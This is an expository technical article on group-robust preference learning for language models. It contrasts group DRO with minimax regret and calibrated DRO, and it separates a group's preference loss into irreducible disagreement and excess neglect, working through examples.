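# Telling disagreement from neglect in group-robust preference learning

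## What a group's preference loss contains

Preference learning is a stage in training language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer people chose. Each comparison is stored as a preference pair, which contains the prompt, both answers and the person's choice. These people differ in country, age, profession and taste. Group-robust preference learning sorts them into groups and tries to train a model that does acceptably for every group, especially the one it currently serves worst. To find that group, most methods look for the highest preference loss, which combines the effects of disagreement and neglect.

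### From choices to a loss

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each response a score, the reward $r$, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$, $y_2$ are the responses. If their scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to 90%. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, describes each choice as a Bernoulli draw, or the toss of a weighted coin. The next choice therefore can't be predicted with certainty even when every score is known exactly.

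A reward model is a neural network that computes such scores. Developers fit it by minimizing the log loss, which for each recorded choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person picked. The loss is 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if that probability was 90%, 0.693 if it was 50%, and 2.303 if it was 10%. A group's preference loss is the average log loss over its pairs.

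In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce responses with high reward, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it close to its starting point. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a separate reward model. They solved for the reward under which a given language model would be optimal. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, that reward is $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start. The prompt term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt, so the same log loss can train the language model directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reward modeling therefore both produce a log loss for each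 group.

### Why train for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all pairs, so each group's weight is proportional to the number of pairs it supplies. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed that a single reward model fitted to pooled data minimizes this loss when it predicts the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares of the data. In their test with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4, as the ratio of majority to minority users went from 1:1 to 10:1, the reward model's accuracy on the minority fell from 70.4% to 42%, while its accuracy on the majority rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

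Newer results are similar. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a plain Bradley-Terry model on DSP, a benchmark of preference styles, and measured 78.76% accuracy for the majority and 31.47% for minorities. Noise in the minorities' choices cannot explain accuracy this far below chance, since reversing the model's predictions for those users would make them right more than two-thirds of the time. The model had instead learned other users' preferences. Their own method, which trains a reward model for each group and then merges the results into one model, raised minority accuracy to 74.47% and kept majority accuracy at 78.72%.

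Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) attacks the problem through the objective. In place of the average it minimizes the largest group loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g$ for the loss of group $g$. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the model on the reweighted data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed what it can do for image classifiers. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, mostly in the matching combination. A network trained on the average loss classified 97.3% of test images correctly but only 60.0% in its worst group. Group DRO with early stopping, which keeps the network from fitting the training data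 perfectly, reached 86.0% in the worst group and 93.2% on average.

The method has since spread to language models. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to DPO. *TPO* (2026) describes it as an established approach in robust RLHF, and *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to reasoning problems grouped by difficulty.

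A high group loss is harder to interpret for preferences than for bird photographs. A photograph of a gull has a correct label, so a good enough classifier could bring every group's loss close to zero, and a high loss is a fair sign that the classifier has failed the group. But two people who prefer different answers to the same prompt may both be right about what they like, and no model can then give a high probability to both choices. Ramesh and colleagues name two reasons why a group may lag, unbalanced data and the difficulty of learning that group. The group weights in their method rise with the loss whatever the reason.

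### The entropy and the divergence

A few lines of algebra separate the two. Take one comparison, and let $p$ be the probability that a member of the group chooses response 1. Annotation researchers call such a share a soft label, and a single person's choice a hard label. Let $q$ be the probability that the model predicts. With probability $p$ the model pays $-\log q$, and otherwise it pays $-\log(1-q)$, so its expected loss is

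$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

Adding and subtracting $p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$ gives

$$\underbrace{-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\text{divergence } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The entropy depends only on the group. It is zero when everyone always makes the same choice, and it peaks at 0.693 nats when the choices split evenly. The Kullback-Leibler divergence also depends on the model. Since $\log z \le z-1$ for every positive $z$, minus the divergence is at most $(q-p)+(p-q)=0$, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero only when $q=p$. A model therefore minimizes its loss by predicting the true share, and the loss that remains is the entropy.

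A group's irreducible loss is the entropy averaged over all of its comparisons. Its excess loss, defined here as the loss above the irreducible loss, is the divergence averaged over the same comparisons. The argument also applies beyond preferences. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) derives the same split for time series forecasts, and *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) gives a version for every proper scoring rule, meaning every penalty that a forecaster minimizes on average by stating the true probability.

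### Two groups, one neglected

Suppose members of group A choose response 1 in 90% of cases, and the model predicts 70%. Members of group B choose it in 60% of cases, and the model predicts 60%. The predictions can differ because the groups answer different questions, or because the model receives the user's group as an input (a group-conditioned policy).

| | True share | Prediction | Loss | Irreducible loss | Excess loss |
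|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 70% | 0.441 | 0.325 | 0.116 |
| Group B | 60% | 60% | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |

Group DRO puts its weight on B because B has the higher loss. But the prediction for B is already perfect, so further training on B cannot lower that loss. The model could improve only on A, which gets no weight. Even if the prediction for A fell from 70% to 52%, the objective would not change, because A's loss would rise only to 0.662, still below B's 0.673.

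The problem is worse when both groups answer the same question and the model cannot tell them apart, because it must then make one prediction for everybody. With groups of equal size, a model trained on the average loss predicts 75%, which leaves A with an excess of 0.072 and B with 0.054. A model trained with group DRO predicts 60%, where B's loss is lowest. B's excess falls to zero, but A's rises to 0.226, three times its value under average training.

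The model neglects A by underestimating the strength of its preference, which counting errors would not reveal. A predictor that always picks the likelier response is wrong for 10% of A's choices and 40% of B's. These are the groups' Bayes errors, the lowest error rates any predictor could reach, and a model that predicts 70% for A and 60% for B reaches both. But A's true share of 90% corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20, while a prediction of 70% corresponds to a gap of 0.85. With $\beta = 1$, a language model optimized on the true rewards would multiply its starting odds of giving response 1 rather than response 2 by 9, while one optimized on the estimated rewards would multiply them by 2.3. Whether this does serious harm depends on the responses, but the loss from this underestimate is the only part of either group's loss that better training could remove.

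Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, produced the same effect in an actual training run. They trained a simple linear classifier on three groups, two with 450 examples each and one with 100, and randomly flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. Even a perfect predictor would have an average loss of about 0.50 nats per example on these labels. Group DRO ended up training only on the noisy group. Its worst-group loss on test data was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their alternative method, which picks the group whose training most helps all groups together. Because the noise was artificial and the model tiny, the experiment shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens with real preferences.

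### Where the irreducible part comes from

Group B's 60% could arise in several ways. Each member might choose response 1 six times out of ten, which is self-inconsistency. Or 60% of the members might always choose response 1 and the other 40% always choose response 2, which is within-group disagreement. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a case with the same proportions, in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. A model trained on the average leans towards directness and suits the 40% badly.

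The split may also depend on something the people knew and the model did not, such as whether the person asking was a child. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls this hidden context and notes that preference learning implicitly assumes there is none. Mistakes also add to the irreducible loss, whether they come from people or, as *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) mentions, from language models that stand in for annotators.

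In all these cases, a predictor given only the prompt and the group has a loss of 0.673 nats. If it is also given the chooser's identity, its loss stays at 0.673 for wavering members but falls to zero for steadfast members with opposite tastes. Real groups probably lie in between. Suppose half of B's members choose response 1 with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. The group's share is again 60%, but a predictor told which half each person belongs to has an average loss of 0.468 nats, so 0.205 nats of the "irreducible" loss is reducible.

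How much of the loss is irreducible depends on what information the predictor has. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits the expected log loss of a predictor with limited information into three terms: the divergence from the best prediction possible with that information, the value of the extra information available to a better-informed predictor, and the entropy that remains even with that extra information. The middle term counts as irreducible for the first predictor and as excess for the better-informed one.

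In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem in medicine, where hospitals run different tests on different patients. They proved that if two groups come from the same population and doctors record extra tests for one of them, that group's best achievable loss is no higher than the other's, provided its model can ignore the extra tests. A gap in loss between the groups therefore need not reflect a difference between the patients or a fault in training.

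### Where the excess comes from

The simplest cause of a group's preference loss is too little data. A reward model trained on few of a group's choices has little basis for predicting the rest, and models trained from different random starts will often make different predictions. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifiers, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, which had only 56 training images, and 1.0 point lower for the largest.

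The model may also be unable to represent the group's preferences. Suppose that a third of a group rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Then two thirds of the group prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent this cycle, and the best fit gives all three responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. The resulting loss is 0.693, while the irreducible loss is 0.637, and more data would not reduce the difference.

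The usual definition of excess loss does not reveal this problem. Konti and colleagues, like Agarwal and Zhang (2022) in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, subtract from a group's loss the best-in-class loss, which is the lowest loss the given kind of model can reach for that group. By this measure, the group with circular preferences has no excess loss. The definition is sensible for training, since training can only select among models of that kind, but it is too lenient for judging how well the system serves people.

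The remaining cause is that training gives more weight to other groups. A shared model has to compromise, and training on the average loss favors the groups with the most data. Group DRO was designed to address this cause. Giving a group more weight does not supply missing context or make a rigid model more flexible, and if the group is small, it can only make the model fit the same few examples more closely. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) matches remedies to causes in a similar way, using a decomposition for error rates and squared errors. It recommends collecting more examples if groups differ because of small samples, using a more flexible model if the current one fits one group badly, and measuring further variables if outcomes are noisier in one group. It also proves that when noise levels differ, equalizing the groups' expected errors requires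 either new information or predictions that are worse than the best possible for at least one group.

### Which part is large?

A developer who sees a loss of 0.673 for one group and 0.441 for another therefore knows very little about which group the model neglects. The developer also needs each group's irreducible loss, which is hard to estimate from preference datasets because they often hold only one choice per comparison. That choice is a hard label, which is the same whether 60% or 99% of the group would have made it. Chen and colleagues warn that noise estimates are not guaranteed to converge without further assumptions about the data.

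Comparing models can partly separate irreducible loss from excess loss. Irreducible loss is the same for every model with the same information, so any difference between two such models' losses on a group is a difference in excess loss. The model with the higher loss is therefore neglecting the group by at least that difference. Failing to find a better model is much weaker evidence that the group is not neglected, because the search may have been too short or the data too limited. When a group's loss does not fall, it can remain unclear how much of it is irreducible and how much a better model could remove.

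## Theory: worst-case loss against worst-case regret

Since irreducible loss distorts the comparison between groups, one remedy is to subtract it before looking for the worst-off group. Agarwal and Zhang built a training objective on this idea, which they call minimax regret optimization. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of models that training can choose from, and $L_g(f)$ the expected loss of model $f$ on group $g$. Group DRO looks for

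$$f_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_g \; L_g(f)$$

and minimax regret optimization for

$$f_{\text{MRO}} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_g \; \Big[ L_g(f) - \min_{f' \in \mathcal{F}} L_g(f') \Big]$$

The inner minimum is the group's best-in-class loss, so the bracketed term is the group's excess loss, or regret. Subtracting this minimum would not change which model is best when training on the average loss, because it lowers the average by the same constant for every model. When training minimizes the maximum over groups, the subtraction can change which group counts as worst.

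Abraham Wald advocated the worst-case loss criterion in 1945, and Leonard Savage proposed regret in 1951 because Wald's criterion seemed too conservative (Kurtz and van Parys, *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, 2026).

### A constant and a coin

Agarwal and Zhang's Proposition 1 uses only two groups and two candidate models. One group always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose a single estimate for both groups, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the outcome.

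On the constant group, the loss is $(0.3-0.1)^2 = 0.04$ for the estimate 0.3 and $(0.6-0.1)^2 = 0.25$ for the estimate 0.6. On the coin, the expected loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the coin's mean of 0.5, plus the coin's variance of 0.25, which gives 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6.

| Estimate | Loss on constant | Loss on coin | Worst loss | Regret on constant | Regret on coin | Worst regret |
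|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Group DRO selects 0.6, and minimax regret selects 0.3. Compared with 0.3, an estimate of 0.6 lowers the coin group's loss by 0.03 and raises the constant group's loss by 0.21. The two methods still disagree if the learner may give any number instead of choosing from the short menu. Group DRO then selects 0.5, the coin's mean, which leaves the constant group with an avoidable loss of 0.16. Minimax regret still selects 0.3, which leaves each group with an avoidable loss of 0.04.

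### What the largest loss leaves out

The same thing happens whenever one group is noisy enough. Let $h$ be the group with the highest best-in-class loss. No model can reduce the maximum group loss below that level, so any model that reaches it on $h$ and keeps every other group's loss at or below it is optimal for group DRO, however much these models differ in their losses on the other groups.

For preferences, the range of tied models can be very wide. In the earlier example, 90% of group A and 60% of group B prefer response 1. If a model predicts each group separately and is right about B, any prediction for A between 52% and 99.8% gives group DRO's objective the same value. That range runs from near indifference to near unanimity. Minimax regret has a single solution here, 90% for A and 60% for B.

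If the model must make one prediction for both groups, minimax regret gives 76%, where each group's excess loss is 0.064 nats. For A, this is far below the 0.226 under group DRO but only slightly below the 0.072 under average training.

Worst-case regret also ignores changes in any group whose regret stays below the maximum. If groups A and B want different values for a shared prediction and the best compromise leaves each with a regret of 0.064, a third group's regret can rise to 0.064 without changing the objective. But that threshold depends on how much the groups' preferences conflict within one model, whereas group DRO's depends on the disagreement inside the most divided group and can be far higher.

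### When group DRO collapses onto one group

Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, found the exact condition for linear regression, where a model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Write $\theta$ for the model's coefficients, $\beta_g$ for the coefficients that suit group $g$ best, $\Sigma_g$ for the matrix of average products of the group's measurements, and $\sigma_g^2$ for the variance that the best coefficients leave unexplained. The group's loss is

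$$L_g(\theta) = (\theta-\beta_g)^{\top}\Sigma_g(\theta-\beta_g) + \sigma_g^2$$

The first term is the regret and the second is noise. Group DRO returns the noisiest group's coefficients whenever that group's noise is at least as large as each other group's total loss under those coefficients. Minimax regret drops the noise term and returns a single group's coefficients only if all groups have the same ones. When the groups' measurements have the same $\Sigma_g$, its solution is the center of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the $\beta_g$.

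Suppose there is one measurement, with variance 1, and the best slope is 1 in a group with noise variance 5 and −1 in a group with noise variance 0.5. Group DRO returns the slope 1, where the losses are 5 and 4.5, and the second group's loss is 4 above its minimum. Minimax regret returns the slope 0, where each group's loss is 1 above its minimum.

Mo and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 1,000 examples each. As they made the noise levels more unequal, the worst regret rose substantially under group DRO but held steady under minimax regret. With equal noise, the two methods have the same solution.

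Minimizing worst-case regret had less of an advantage on their real data. They predicted the time to failure of transplanted kidneys for 41,799 patients at 100 centers, and the methods had about the same worst-case regret, with ordinary pooled training doing slightly better. Group DRO did clearly worse only after they added artificial noise to one center's outcomes. The centers already differed in noise before that, so unequal noise alone is not enough to make group DRO fail. As the condition above implies, the gap in noise has to be large compared with the differences between the groups' best models. These experiments do not test whether it is that large for preference data.

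### Guarantees from finite data

A developer never sees the expected losses in these formulas, only averages over a sample. Agarwal and Zhang's main theorem says how much this costs. If training selects the model with the smallest worst-case regret on $n$ examples, then with high probability its true regret on every group is at most

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \max_g \text{Regret}_g(f) \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}} + \frac{B\,d}{n}\right)$$

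The first term is the regret that remains under the best compromise. The second is sampling error, in which $d$ measures the complexity of the model class and the number of groups. The theorem treats each group as a reweighting of the whole dataset. $B$ is the largest weight that any example receives, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest average squared weight. The smallest group determines both. If it makes up a share $p$ of the data, its examples have weight $1/p$ and all others have weight 0, so $B$ and $\sigma^2$ both equal $1/p$. The leading error is then $\sqrt{d/(np)}$, where $np$ is the number of examples from that group.

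The smallest group therefore determines the guarantee for every group. A group's share of the population matters in a similar way in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026), which also compares each group's loss with that of the group's own best model. An error bound of 0.01 over the whole population still allows an excess loss of 0.2 within a group that makes up 5% of it.

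The theorem assumes that the list of groups is finite, that the loss changes at a limited rate as the prediction changes, and that the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Log loss breaks the last assumption because a confident wrong prediction can make it arbitrarily large. A developer can fix this by clipping predictions to between 1% and 99%, which caps the loss at about 4.6 nats, and then rescaling the loss to between 0 and 1.

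Agarwal and Zhang give a parallel bound for group DRO, on the loss instead of the regret. If several groups have normally distributed outcomes with the same mean but different variances, the regret bound keeps each group's loss close to that group's own variance, while the group DRO bound only keeps it close to the largest variance. The model trained with group DRO is worse in the coin example, although a looser bound alone does not prove that a model is worse.

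Regret also has a statistical advantage because it compares two models on the same examples, which cancels much of the noise they share. For squared loss and a model class that contains every average of two of its members, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if some model has almost no regret on any group. Agarwal and Zhang construct a pair of distributions on which group DRO can't match this rate, because its worst-case loss approaches the optimum no faster than $\sqrt{(\ln n)/n}$.

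Mo and colleagues extend the guarantee to groups absent from the training data. They assume that the observed groups are drawn at random from a larger population of groups, and that nearly-worst groups are not vanishingly rare in that population. The extended guarantee has another error term, which shrinks as the number of observed groups grows.

Agarwal and Zhang also offer a rescaled version, which divides each group's regret by a number that is larger for groups with less data. The sampling error in each group's guarantee then depends on that group's own data, so a large group's guarantee is no longer limited by the smallest group's. This is a clear gain if one model is best for everyone. If the groups want different things, the rescaling is awkward for a method meant to protect minorities, because it gives less weight to a small group's regret. The divisor for a group with 4% of the data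 is about five times as large as for a group with 96%, so a regret of 0.05 in the small group counts about the same as 0.01 in the large one.

### Computing the solution

Group DRO can start training at once, but minimax regret requires every group's best-in-class loss, which nobody knows in advance. Agarwal and Zhang treat the problem as a game between a player who picks the model and a player who puts weights on the groups. In each round, the first player trains a model from scratch to minimize the weighted loss on the sample. The second multiplies each group's weight by $\exp(\eta \cdot \text{regret})$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. With $n$ examples, their analysis requires about $n^2$ rounds to bring the optimization error down to the level of the sampling error, so 10,000 examples would require about 100 million complete training runs.

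Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replaced the repeated training with small steps. They renamed the problem minimax excess risk optimization, since "regret" has another meaning in online learning. Their simpler method has three stages:

1. Train a separate specialist model for each of the $m$ groups, for $T$ steps each.
2. Estimate each specialist's loss on $T$ fresh examples from its group.
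3. Subtract these estimates from the group losses and play the game, with $T$ small updates to the shared model and to the weights.

The error after the last stage is of order $\sqrt{(\log m)/T}$. Up to the logarithmic factor, no method can reach this error with fewer examples in the worst case, even for plain group DRO.

A second version runs all the stages together, so a developer can stop at any time. In each round it draws one example from every group, updates the specialists, and then updates the shared model and the weights. The weight update uses the gradient of the objective with respect to the weights, which is the list of the groups' regrets. It estimates each regret as the shared model's loss on the new example minus the specialist's loss on the same example. A specialist that is still training has some excess loss of its own, which biases the estimate downward by that amount.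 Zhang and colleagues prove that the bias fades fast enough to keep the total error after $t$ rounds at order $1/\sqrt{t}$, up to logarithmic factors.

This bias can hide neglect. A group whose specialist is still poor, because the task is hard or the examples are few, looks better served than it is and receives too little weight. Zhang and colleagues show that errors in the estimated minimal losses add at most twice the largest such error to the final optimization error. If every specialist is within 0.02 of its group's minimum loss, the worst-case regret is at most 0.04 higher than it otherwise would be. Konti and colleagues show that only the spread of the errors affects the solution, so an error common to all groups doesn't change it.

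When groups have different amounts of data, the basic method can use only as many examples from each group as the smallest group has. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a weighted version, similar to Agarwal and Zhang's rescaling, whose sampling error for group $i$ is of order $1/n_{\min} + 1/\sqrt{n_i}$ up to logarithms. With 400 examples in the smallest group and 10,000 in a larger one, the scale of the larger group's error falls from 0.05 to 0.0125, but the smallest group's error does not improve.

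Training a specialist for every group takes a lot of compute when there are many groups. Zhang and colleagues mention a shortcut that subtracts the loss of one reference model, trained on all groups, from each group's loss. This is a form of calibrated DRO. The difference is no longer a regret, so if the reference model neglects a group, the subtraction hides that neglect.

Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, later reduced the computation needed by revisiting a fixed dataset. For ten groups of 10,000 examples and a target error of 0.001, their formula gives about 1.5 million units of computation, against 23 million for Zhang and colleagues' method and over a trillion for Agarwal and Zhang's, leaving out constants and some logarithms. The advantage over Zhang and colleagues disappears at a target of about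 0.015. Sampling error in groups of this size is of a similar order, so the speed-up mostly adds precision that the data can't support. Gu and Xu (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Mirror Descent Algorithms for Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, handle models whose gradients are unavailable. They change the parameters slightly in random directions, measure how the loss changes, and still reach an error of order $1/\sqrt{t}$.

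The proofs by Zhang and colleagues and in the two later papers require each group's loss to be a convex function of the model's parameters. Bradley-Terry log loss is convex when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, for instance when a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model. It is not convex when the developer trains the whole network, so the convergence rates are not guaranteed for language models, though they can still serve as a guide.

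### Objections to regret

Agarwal and Zhang themselves give a case where regret leads to a worse choice. Their Example 1 has two groups and three models, with these losses (the third model's loss on group 1 is slightly above 0.5, here 0.51):

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

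Minimax regret selects $f_2$, which lowers group 1's loss by 0.01 and raises group 2's by 0.5. Group DRO selects $f_3$, which Agarwal and Zhang call "arguably the right choice."

They suggest that such cases arise when the groups' best models differ greatly, possibly because of overfitting. If $f_1$ scores perfectly on group 1 because it overfits, that group's true best-in-class loss is above zero. If it is above 0.01, the worst regret of $f_3$ falls below 0.5, and minimax regret selects $f_3$ too. But if the perfect score is real, this reply fails, and the problem comes from comparing models only by their maximum. Group DRO has the same problem, since it selects a model with losses of 0.50 and 0.49 over one with losses of 0.51 and 0.10. The example is a good reason for accepting a tiny increase in the worst value when it brings a large improvement elsewhere, whether the values are losses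 or regrets.

It also shows that minimax regret, unlike worst-case loss, can change its choice when a model that neither criterion would select is removed. Removing $f_1$ raises group 1's best-in-class loss to 0.5 and lowers the worst regret of $f_3$ to 0.01, so minimax regret switches from $f_2$ to $f_3$. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which estimates what stakeholders value in organ allocation, avoids regret over a fixed set of policies for the related reason that a regret bound for one set does not generally carry over to another.

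In preference learning, the class of available models changes whenever a developer adopts a larger network or lets the model see the user's group. A regret figure therefore means little without a description of the class. Regret stops depending on the class once the class contains the true choice probabilities of every group. The best-in-class loss then equals the irreducible loss, and adding more models with the same information can't lower it.

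Kurtz and van Parys object that regret is too optimistic. A decision that minimizes regret can protect less in the worst case than one based on the forecast alone, because it may give up savings in likely and bad scenarios to do better in the best ones. They add that regret problems often become intractable even when the underlying problem is linear. Both points are stronger in their setting, where a planner faces many possible futures and only one will happen. User groups are all present at once, so a gain for an easily predicted group benefits real people and doesn't depend on luck. With a finite list of groups and convex losses, minimizing worst-case regret also remains a convex problem. Their objection still holds in one respect, because by definition no model has a lower worst-group loss than the one group DRO aims for. A developer who must keep every group's loss under a fixed limit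 should therefore minimize worst-case loss.

Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023) raise a more technical challenge to worst-case regret in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They use labeled data from several sources to predict outcomes in a new, unlabeled population, which they assume is a mixture of the sources. They agree that worst-case squared error favors the noisiest source. But they prove that when prior knowledge restricts the mixture to an arbitrary convex set, minimizing worst-case regret is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. In one tractable case, where the set is a small region around a best guess, the regret solution is the best guess itself whatever the region's size, so the degree of uncertainty has no effect.

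The difficulty of minimizing worst-case regret depends on the prior knowledge about how the sources are mixed. Wang and colleagues show that when any mixture of the sources is possible, the solution follows from a standard quadratic program. This case covers group-robust preference learning, because the worst mixture of a finite list of groups is always a single group.

Wang and colleagues' alternative measures a model by its reward, defined here as its improvement in squared error over always predicting zero. The noise appears in both errors and cancels, and the problem is easy to solve for any convex set. Mo and colleagues respond that this criterion pulls the solution towards zero. With two groups whose slopes are 1 and −1, minimax regret and the reward criterion both return 0. Adding 2 to each slope gives 3 and 1. Minimax regret then returns their midpoint, 2, while the reward criterion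 returns 1. If one group's best slope is zero, the reward criterion returns zero for everyone.

On binary preference data, the reward criterion is equivalent to group DRO because its benchmark has the same loss in every group. If the two choices are coded as 1 and −1, always predicting zero gives a squared error of exactly 1 in every group, however divided its members are. In log loss, the corresponding 50% prediction gives every group a loss of 0.693 nats. Subtracting the same number from every group's loss leaves their order unchanged. A benchmark that predicts some groups better than others would change the order, but the developer would have to justify choosing it.

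## Theory and practice: choosing a reference loss for each group

Calibrated DRO needs a number for every group before training starts, and the choice of numbers determines whom the training helps. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, gave the method its general form:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \big[\, L_g(\theta) - R_g \,\big]$$

Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the loss of group $g$ under a model with parameters $\theta$, and $R_g$ is the group's reference loss. If every group has the same reference loss, the formula becomes group DRO. If each reference is the group's best-in-class loss, it becomes the worst-case regret that Agarwal and Zhang minimize. A developer can also choose other reference losses.

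### References and training weights

Changing the references has much the same effect as changing the mix of training data. Słowik and Bottou prove this by comparing calibrated DRO with ordinary training on a weighted average of the group losses, with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

Their Theorem 1 says that at any local solution of calibrated DRO, meaning a model that no small change improves, the slope of the weighted average of the group losses is zero for some set of weights. Otherwise some small step would lower every group's loss at once. That would also lower the largest difference in the formula, so the model would not be a local solution.

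Theorem 3 starts from a model at a local minimum of any weighted average of the group losses. If the references are that model's own group losses, the difference between each group's loss and its reference is zero. A small change to the model could then improve the calibrated objective only by lowering every group's loss. That would also lower the weighted average, which is impossible at a local minimum.

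A developer who mixes data in fixed proportions therefore implicitly chooses a reference loss for each group. When the losses are convex, the match between proportions and reference losses is exact, and giving a group more weight is equivalent to lowering its reference loss.

For neural networks the match is looser, because a point of zero slope can be a maximum. Słowik and Bottou construct a case with one parameter $w$ and two groups, whose losses are $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$ plus a tiny term that gives each a minimum. The larger of the two losses is lowest at $w=0$, where both equal 0.76. But the equal-weight average has a local maximum there, so training on it moves $w$ to one side, lowering one group's loss and raising the other's. Algorithms that alternate between training on weighted data and adjusting the weights can't settle at such a solution. Słowik and Bottou consider it "a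 safe bet" that large networks usually avoid the problem, since their loss surfaces are almost flat along the path of training except in a few upward-curving directions, but they do not test this. If they are right, a well-chosen mix of data could do most of what group DRO does for a language model.

### What the references permit

Suppose again that 90% of group A and 60% of group B prefer response 1, and that the model must make one prediction for both. Different references then give these results:

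| Reference for A | Reference for B | Prediction | Equivalent weight on A | Excess loss, A | Excess loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 0.226 | 0 |
| 0.398 | 0.727 | 75% | 50% | 0.072 | 0.054 |
| 0.325 | 0.673 | 76% | 54% | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 0.275 | 0.673 | 79% | 63% | 0.043 | 0.093 |

The first row is group DRO, the second reproduces average training with groups of equal size, and the third uses the irreducible losses as references. In every row but the first, B's loss exceeds A's by the difference between their references. (In the first row the references are equal, but the losses would be equal only at a prediction of 50%, which would raise both to 0.693.) The difference between two groups' references is thus the gap in loss that the developer accepts between them.

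The last row gives A priority, since B's excess loss may exceed A's by 0.05 nats. Słowik and Bottou think it is sometimes right to favor a group this way. Their example is voice assistants that recognize some accents poorly. Speakers with those accents get discouraged and use the product less, so they supply less data, and the next version works even worse for them.

References and weights can express the same policies, but Słowik and Bottou prefer references because they have natural starting values. For group A, one such value is the loss of a model built for A alone, which people can measure and discuss, whereas it is hard to say whether a weight of 54% is fair to A.

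### A five-step recipe

That loss is also the usual choice of reference, and Słowik and Bottou build their practical advice around it:

1. Identify the groups at risk, considering future users and past discrimination. Each group needs at least enough data for a reliable measurement of its loss.
2. For each group in isolation, find the lowest loss that the chosen kind of model can reach.
3. Decide whether these losses are acceptable. If they are not, find out why, and fix the cause before going on.
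4. Train one model with these losses as references, so that it serves each group almost as well as a dedicated model would. It may have to be larger than any single group's model.
5. Release the model on a trial basis and examine the cases it handles worst. If they point to a group that step 1 missed, add the group and start again.

Step 3 comes before any robust training because no choice of references can bring a group's loss below the best-in-class loss. If a shared model's loss on a group is lower than that group's reference, the reference was too high, and the new loss should replace it.

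### Earlier uses in language modeling

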